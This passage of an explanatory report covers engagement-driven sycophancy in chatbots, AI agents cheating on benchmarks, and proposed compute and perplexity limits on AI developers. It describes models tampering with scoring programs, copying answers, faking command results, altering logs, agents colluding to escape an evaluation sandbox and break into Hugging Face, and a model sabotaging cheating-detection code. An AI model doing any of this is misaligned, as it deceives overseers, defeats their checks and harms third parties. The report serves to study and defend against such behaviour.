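The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot agrees with a false claim. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement, so it is 0.5 in the example with a gap of +0.5. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the trained model least. It requires software that can recognise agreement, even when the chatbot expresses it only through its choice of facts. Training might also find answers that this software misjudges.

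### Fifteen versions of a Meta chatbot

Meta has published the fullest record of a company repeating this loop on a real product. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe chatbots that play characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by the following spring. A typical round after the launch went like this:

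1. Collect recent conversations from users and internal testers.
2. Ask trained annotators which of two replies is more engaging.
3. Train a reward model on their choices.
4. Train a new chatbot, using the reward model's scores.
5. Compare it with the current chatbot in a seven-day A/B test, then start again.

The tests measured engagement by *breadth*, which is how regularly people used the chatbots during the week, and *depth*, which is the amount of use per person among those who used them at all. The table also gives the reward model's *win rate*, which is how often it ranked the new version's replies above the old one's, on conversations from users and from internal testers.

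| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, users | Win rate, testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

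By Nie and colleagues' own figures, six of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth, although they report seven. Each measure rose for seven versions, but version 8 lost a little breadth and a different version did not gain depth. Five versions had statistically significant gains on each measure. Some of the gains in versions 9 and 10 came from letting the chatbots send pictures.

Version 12 is a case of over-optimisation with real users. The reward model strongly preferred version 12's replies to the old version's on users' conversations, but preferred the old version's on testers' conversations. Depth fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies on which the reward model was unreliable, and decided to keep future win rates below 65%, ideally at about 60%.

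The evidence for that ceiling is weak. Versions 11 and 14 exceeded it on users' conversations and were among the most successful. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 all stayed within it, but by their own figures version 14 did not. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But one failure is not enough to establish either rule.

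The reward models also became less accurate within months. One trained on data up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices on 72.5% of that month's comparisons, but on only 57.5% of those from late December. A model retrained with the December data matched 74.2%. In an A/B test of the chatbots, training on conversations with the latest version produced 10.6% more depth than training on conversations with older versions.

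Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up, but judged the predictions unfit for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users often skipped the button when the chatbot asked a useful question and pressed it for the final answer, so the predicted scores were higher for long answers than for questions. Many pressed it while saying goodbye, when flattery is common. People also gave thumbs-up at very different rates in different kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a model could predict ratings from the type of conversation, regardless of the reply's quality. It could also predict them from how happy the user had seemed earlier. Meta kept the predictions only as an extra score for choosing replies for training examples.

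Removing a bias from the reward model did not always keep it out of the chatbot's replies. Meta hid all emojis from the reward model in one experiment, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Scores on MATH, a test of difficult mathematics problems, fell from 68.0% for the original Llama model to 35.4% for version 2, then partly recovered to 50.5% for version 7 and 58.7% for version 14. The early drop and later recovery suggest that the pursuit of engagement was not the cause. There is more reason to suspect the pursuit of engagement in the case of one coding test, where scores fell from 86.0% for the original model to 70.0% for version 8 and 55.8% for version 14.

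Other measures improved along with engagement. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. The rate of needless refusals in users' conversations fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15. Users would presumably welcome both changes.

Nie and colleagues define their goal as raising engagement. They describe the reward model as a stand-in for engagement, and their safeguards are meant to keep its scores in line with actual engagement. They do not report whether people who talked to the chatbots more were happier, less lonely or better informed. The same results could have come from a chatbot that helped users or from one that merely made it harder for them to stop.

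### What users prefer and what helps them

Other evidence suggests that preference is an unreliable guide to benefit. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

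Users' ratings can also differ from their engagement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an AI designed to be objective scored 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. But people exchanged about as many messages with the objective version (3.57 on average) as with the most sycophantic one (3.28). Users rated the objective version lower, but their ratings of the ordinary version did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic versions, so extra flattery did little to raise ratings in this study.

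In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

They then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief, which is hard for the person holding it to notice and therefore to mark down. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its moral judgements, probably because many of these users expressed regret.

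These comparisons are limited because users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Flagged conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people giving feedback had changed.

Sycophancy also continued after the GPT-4o episode. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude behaved sycophantically in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The company described these two subjects as exceptions. Users have few ways to check answers on either subject.

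Randomised trials can test benefit directly, because they compare people assigned to use a chatbot in different ways. Sharma and colleagues cite two from 2025 that followed people over sustained use, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being or psychological and social health. These trials are better evidence than ratings, but they do not rule out benefits for some users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes posts by people who thought ChatGPT's validation had done real good, including for mental health. Others warned that constant validation can isolate people, or said they no longer knew which of ChatGPT's responses to believe.

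### The case for using feedback

Companies have good reasons to keep collecting feedback. Users notice failures that no test covers, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Meta's reward models went out of date within months, so a company that stopped collecting feedback would soon be training on old preferences. Feedback also often rewards accuracy. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, the reward models favoured correcting the user on most prompts, and in those cases optimising against them made sycophancy less common.

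The effect of user feedback also depends on how a company uses it. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers in each of 360 invented conversations designed to lead a chatbot to take over a user's judgement. Users' raw ratings favour replies that do this, but selecting with the reward model made them neither much more nor much less common.

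Meta and OpenAI both eventually gave users' ratings less weight in decisions. Meta uses them to help choose training examples but relies mainly on trained annotators, and OpenAI lets testers' objections block an update that users like. OpenAI's other promise, to reward long-term satisfaction, is harder to keep. The company would have to wait to see whether users stayed satisfied before it could score an answer, or train a model to predict the result. That prediction would be another metric that a chatbot could learn to exploit.

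## Models that raise the score without doing the task, 2025–2026

Developers now test many models as *agents*, which get a task, a computer and some tools, and may work for hours before a program scores the result. In 2025 and 2026 researchers caught agents copying answers, altering scoring programs and exploiting gaps in what the programs checked. The model taking the test can find the flaw by itself, sometimes within a single run, and its developer may not know, whereas in Chicago it was teachers with jobs to protect who changed the answer sheets.

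Some researchers deliberately build exploits to learn how wrong a benchmark's scores could be, while others read records of ordinary runs to learn how often models have exploited a test unprompted. The first method can reveal serious flaws in a benchmark even if no model has ever cheated on it.

### What models did in METR's tests

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes its tests of OpenAI's o3 model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). One task was to write a fast program. o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already worked out, returned it instead of doing the calculation, and interfered with the timing so that its program seemed to take almost no time.

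An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of mainly software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. METR suspects that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program there, but the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different software.

The true rates may be higher, because METR's detection methods can miss cases. On RE-Bench, METR looked for suspiciously high scores and then read those runs. HCAST scores cannot exceed full marks, so METR had another model flag suspicious runs for people to check. When METR tried both methods on runs by an older Claude model, two cases were found by both, one only by checking scores, and two only by having a model flag runs.

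METR tested whether instructions would stop o3 from cheating by adding four different ones to the same task and running each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. Twenty runs are too few to detect a small effect but enough to detect a large one. After one cheating plan, METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan was what the user wanted, and it answered "no" every time. So o3 had not simply misunderstood that task, though on some others it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

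*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a smaller test of five models, also found that o3 cheated most, often after instructions not to.

Cheating has inflated published scores too. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developer claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the software's change history, which contained the official fixes. Its corrected score was 76.2%. The copied answers made up about 20 points of the original score, but the correction lowered it by only five, so the model could probably solve most of those tasks without copying.

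### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of the tests were unfair and that models had seen some of the answers in training. Models tampering with the tests was not among the reasons.

The benchmark was a repaired version of an earlier one. In 2024, OpenAI assigned three engineers to review each of 1,699 software problems and kept 500. By early 2026, the best scores were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests were responsible for the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts.

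A review of 138 problems found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions left out.

Flaws like these make correct solutions fail, so they lower the scores of models that do the task. Wang and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that wrong solutions could pass, which is nearly the opposite of what OpenAI reported. The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had found hard, because OpenAI did not audit the others. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the whole benchmark.

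GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible because their tests were unfair. In one of them, the tests required an option that the instructions did not ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. Each model reproduced the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had the official answers, OpenAI used another model to check that its prompts had not revealed too much.

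OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had marked as suspicious. They judged 249 of them broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% broken. Some flaws raised scores. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

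### Full marks with no task solved

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, presented an agent built to cheat on eight AI benchmarks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that it scored 100% on five agent benchmarks and about 100% on a sixth without solving a single task. It scored about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the eighth.

The team's paper, published in May, extended the audit to ten benchmarks with an automated tool called BenchJack, which works in three stages:

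1. Map how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, and find where the scoring program relies on anything that an agent can change.
2. Search for eight kinds of flaw, such as answers left within the agent's reach or a scoring program that shares a machine with the agent.
3. Write an exploit, run it through the benchmark's official scoring and keep improving it.

BenchJack's exploits may use only information and actions available to a model in an ordinary run. It got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. It found 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The high scores came from a few of the flaws that affected every task.

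BenchJack is instructed to cheat and studies the scoring code in advance, so its results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Wang and colleagues cite METR's work as evidence that models cheat in practice, and give a rate of more than 30% of runs. That figure fits o3 on RE-Bench, where the model could see the scoring program, but METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST.

A flawed test can also reward a model that isn't cheating. According to *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, an agent could pass some tasks on the benchmark τ-bench by doing nothing. A weak model that gave up on those tasks would have passed them without trying to game the test.

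### Answers that pass the tests but fail the task

In October 2026 another team, which included three of the Berkeley researchers, examined what models had submitted. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,862 runs by recent models on five coding benchmarks and audited the 4,487 that had passed. For each of these, an AI auditor listed what the instructions required and wrote new tests for anything the model seemed to have missed. It kept a test only if the official solution passed it. If the model's answer then failed, a second AI reviewer checked whether the test demanded only what the instructions asked for.

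| Benchmark | Runs that passed | Share of those that broke a requirement | Score before the audit | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| All five | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

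The overall figure of 34.4% mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied four fifths of the rejected runs. Its developers wrote its tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks, yet its rejection rate was almost six times that of SWE-bench Verified. Different models produced the runs on the two benchmarks, so the tests may not explain the whole gap.

The table counts honest mistakes as well as gaming, so it does not show how often models gamed the tests. In one rejected run, the tests checked only that a compressed file was smaller than another, and the model gamed them by cutting off the end of its file, which made it smaller but unreadable. In another, the model's code failed in an unusual case that no test covered, a mistake that a careless programmer might make.

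The last column doesn't give fully corrected scores either, because Yao and colleagues rechecked only the runs that had passed. Their audit could only lower a score. OpenAI had found many tests on the two SWE-bench benchmarks that rejected correct solutions, so an audit of the failed runs would presumably have raised some scores.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag, as proof. The agents had no permission to use the internet or contact one another, but they broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

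OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first account, on 21 July, that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. Five weeks later, two longer reports, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), described a stranger motive. METR wrote its report with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

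Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some stuck agents found that they could leave messages in a shared software store, and over several days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved.

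Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, and took it to mean that a scoring model would read the record of each run and reject any flag not obtained through the intended weakness. Hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool that check. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

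OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. METR believes that the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they had worked out. The agents had found a working exploit, but they attacked another company because they expected the test to be harder to cheat than it was. They were trying to raise their score, but the break-in could not help, and OpenAI wrote that they did it all "for no improvement on evaluation score".

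METR found that the agents had also faked command results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the examples it noticed were small trials, but more skilful fakes would have been harder to spot.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove confidential details, though METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. The agents also ran under unusual conditions, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have, and some ran for days. Most of the activity came from an internal research model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents read the messages and refused to take part.

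Training may have encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found agents increasingly searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools, which training then reinforced. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, broke into the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward.

### Whether the habit spreads

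In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a controlled experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real Anthropic programming tasks that they knew were exploitable. The model learned to cheat, and it also became more likely to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to, such as cooperating with malicious users and hiding its aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

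The result depended on how the training instructions described cheating. When the researchers added a line saying that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated in almost every run, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%. A likely explanation is that a model learns to break rules in general when it is rewarded for breaking them, but learns only the specific cheat if it had permission.

The researchers had given the model knowledge of how to cheat and picked tasks where cheating worked, so the experiment shows that learning to game tests can lead to other misconduct, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. Standard safety training on conversations made the damage look smaller than it was, because the model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

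### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it does in ordinary use, which makes tests of its behavior less reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's 2025 system card, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test. In some cases it then misbehaved more often. METR had the same doubt about o3, which cheated in 14 of 20 runs in which its instructions said the work would help scientists with real research. The scenario was contrived, and METR could not rule out that o3 would have acted differently if it had believed the stakes were real.

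A model's rate of misbehavior in a test can be very different from its rate in ordinary use. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised computer systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. This doesn't necessarily mean the model behaved differently because it recognized a test, since those instructions and that software also restrain it directly.

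### What the remedies achieved

Wang and colleagues tested repairs by having a coding agent patch each benchmark and then auditing it again. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack soon found new ones. Only four patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified remained highly exploitable. They found that patches were easy to bypass on benchmarks with riskier designs, such as those that run the agent and the scoring program in the same process, so those benchmarks need to be redesigned.

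On the four benchmarks where patching had worked best, three rounds of patching and auditing brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%. On two of them, BenchJack could no longer find any exploits. Because the patches were responses to BenchJack's own attacks, this is weaker evidence that the benchmarks are secure than if a different attacker had failed.

Extra tests also catch more when they are written after seeing what models do. When Yao and colleagues wrote extra tests for three of the benchmarks without looking at any answers, the tests caught 13.4% of the runs that their full audit had rejected. When they also audited a few runs of each task and reused the resulting tests on the task's other runs, they caught 72.4%, at about 15% of the full audit's cost. But this method was much stricter, and the full audit agreed with only half of its rejections.

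Monitoring what agents do can catch cheating that doesn't show in the score. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, in which a model reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI made that estimate after the breach, when it knew what to look for. The records must also be kept where agents can't alter them. In July some agents altered logs inside their own environments, but METR did not see any succeed in changing the master copy.

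METR warned in 2025 against punishing models in training when a monitor catches them cheating, because a model might learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It suggested fixing the scoring program whenever the monitor finds an exploit. OpenAI now also trains models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, but its August account includes no results.

Private tasks keep answers out of a model's training data. OpenAI recommends them but has not reported whether models game them less. Private tasks would not stop an agent that can alter the scoring program. Keeping the answers private also would not have been enough in July, when the agents worked out ExploitGym's flags from its published code.

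## Single numbers as limits on AI developers, up to December 2026

A company that games a benchmark wants a high score, but when a law or an agreement uses a number to decide which models need extra safeguards, the same company would rather its models looked weak. English hospitals also had to keep a number low, but that number measured waiting times, and patients want short waits for their own sake. A low number on a measure of AI capability is useful only if the model really is less capable.

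### Counting operations

A language model's *training compute* is the total number of additions and multiplications used to train it. A standard estimate is six operations per parameter for each token in the training data, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations.

California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure. It applies to *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other modifications, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

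A developer that crosses the threshold does not have to stop, but it must publish a report on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists further duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send summaries of their risk assessments to the state, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

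The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The total includes computation a developer uses before release to make a model more capable, including computation used to generate artificial training data. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The law then presumes that the model poses *systemic risk*, and the developer has to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

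A compute threshold lets a company know before it starts training whether the law will apply. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, and a regulator who knows how many chips a company is using can make the same calculation. A capability test can't be run until the model exists, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

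According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, partly by excluding every model below the compute threshold.

### What the count misses

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that laws like these assume developers make models more capable by pretraining bigger ones. Developers were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. This uses computation after training, which neither law counts.

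Training methods also improve. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 10²⁵ two years later. A year after that, training it would take well under the European threshold too.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. These figures come from two of the company's founders, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. One of the founders, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. Under SB 53, a company with even one model above that threshold still counts as a frontier developer, but it has to publish release reports only on the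 models above it.

There is little sign that Anthropic was trying to stay below the 10²⁶ threshold. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, and the company has been asking since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10²⁵. A cluster of models just below 10²⁶, like the cluster of waits just under four hours in English emergency departments, would be better evidence of avoidance. As with British money in the 1970s, a relationship seems to have shifted without anyone gaming the metric.

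Compute can still work as a first filter, because a filter only has to pick out the developers who need a closer look. Kaplan accepts that compute may be the most important resource in AI research, since developers also use it for experiments and artificial data. The European law suits this role better than California's, because it lets officials add developers the filter missed and remove those it wrongly included. California's legislators did acknowledge, in a finding reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

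### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting capability more directly. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people may be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if its aims are exactly right. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI may exceed people, and to loosen the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor the model. They favour *perplexity* as the measure of capability, alongside other evaluations.

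Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Then

perplexity = e^(average loss).

If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens, its average loss is 1.39 nats and its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. An average loss of 1.9 nats per token gives a perplexity of e^1.9, or about 6.7. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would forbid perplexity below some level, and a developer trying to avoid the limit would want its model's perplexity to look high.

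The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published the company's figures eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The average loss on OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

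Most benchmarks from GPT-2's time were of little use by the time of GPT-4, but Pachocki expects progress in pretraining to stay informative. Perplexity also has an advantage over compute, because more efficient pretraining lowers the loss even when compute stays the same. It therefore reflects the kind of progress that let capable models stay below the compute threshold. The link between the loss and any particular ability is less clear. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the lower loss caused the leap in mathematics, since everything about the models was improving at once.

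Pachocki admits that perplexity corresponds to no task anyone cares about and misses advances made after pretraining. The lowest possible loss is also unknown, though it must be above zero because some of any text is unpredictable. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.60, but less than a quarter if it were 0.40. It is therefore hard to know how large an advance a given limit allows.

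Nor can outsiders easily compare one company's figure with another's, because companies use different test data and split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, each with a total loss of 380 nats:

| Tokens in the text | Loss per token | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.90 | 6.7 | 0.55 |
| 250 | 1.52 | 4.6 | 0.55 |

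Dividing the loss by bytes instead of tokens removes the difference. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this in a statement quoted by thezvi. Microsoft had tested one of its own models on OpenAI's data and measured a loss of 0.819. That figure is comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft happens to split text into tokens the same way, but Microsoft needed OpenAI's permission to report it.

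### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and describing three drawbacks of using the loss as a limit. One is that the loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. According to 机器之心, Kaplan compares four OpenAI models using a capability score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks.

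| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki had already conceded this point, and OpenAI wants other evaluations alongside perplexity, so the objection applies mainly to using perplexity alone. But those other evaluations would have to measure much of the gain in capability. GPT-5.2 appeared almost three years after GPT-4 with little improvement in pretraining, as thezvi observes, and most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages.

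The second drawback is that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add other training objectives, or leave a mismatch between its training data and the format of the test. These changes don't have to weaken the finished product, and customers do not pay for a low loss. To look weaker on a broad index of capability, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and Kaplan thinks auditors could detect the lie more easily.

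Two days earlier, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had given the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity. A milder version would be enough to get round a limit. If one token in 200 contains a Z, and a model with an average loss of 0.76 gives each of those tokens a probability of one in a billion, its loss on each is 20.7 nats. Its average loss then rises to 0.86, not far from GPT-4.5's.

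Auditors would spot that trick. Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, and honest disputes over what counts as a trick, for example when a company changes how it splits text into tokens. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company has hidden.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on one way of improving a model makes the others more attractive. Developers could build on smaller pretrained models and use far more reinforcement learning, or move some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where it would not count toward the limit. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model describes a similar effect, in which a bonus for one task draws effort from another.

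Kaplan thinks heavy reinforcement learning is the more dangerous route. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments, and a scoring flaw in one can teach a model to chase points. The company says flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also compares four Claude models that went through the later training stages together. Automated audits gave the smallest, Haiku 5.5, a misalignment score of 3.19 (lower is better) and the largest, Fable 5.2, 2.67. He calls this evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved well for that reason.

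OpenAI worries about a different risk. Better pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for monitors that read written reasoning to check. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but expects monitors to improve alongside the models they check, because monitors are models too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

Kaplan would keep the loss as an early warning and also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he also sees these measures working with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for companies to wait for a period after training a frontier model before using it to develop stronger AI.

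Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlighted the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 and argued that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. Larsen and colleagues, writing before Kaplan's reply, still favoured a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because companies could amend the limit as they discovered its faults. They worried more that researchers would keep finding better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly.

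### Compute and perplexity compared

Developers calculate both numbers themselves. Outsiders can roughly check a compute figure against the chips a company owns and how long it ran them. But OpenAI measures perplexity on its own private code, so outsiders cannot verify the results, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes. They also cannot directly compare results from different companies' scales. Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's measure and GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761 on OpenAI's, although Anthropic's capability index puts them only three points apart. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set.

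A developer can make perplexity look worse with a few adjustments to the training run. Lowering the compute figure without losing capability is much harder, because it requires a better training method, though the developer would probably be looking for one anyway. A limit based on perplexity may therefore be easier to evade than one based on compute, even though perplexity may be the better guide to capability when nobody has a reason to distort it.

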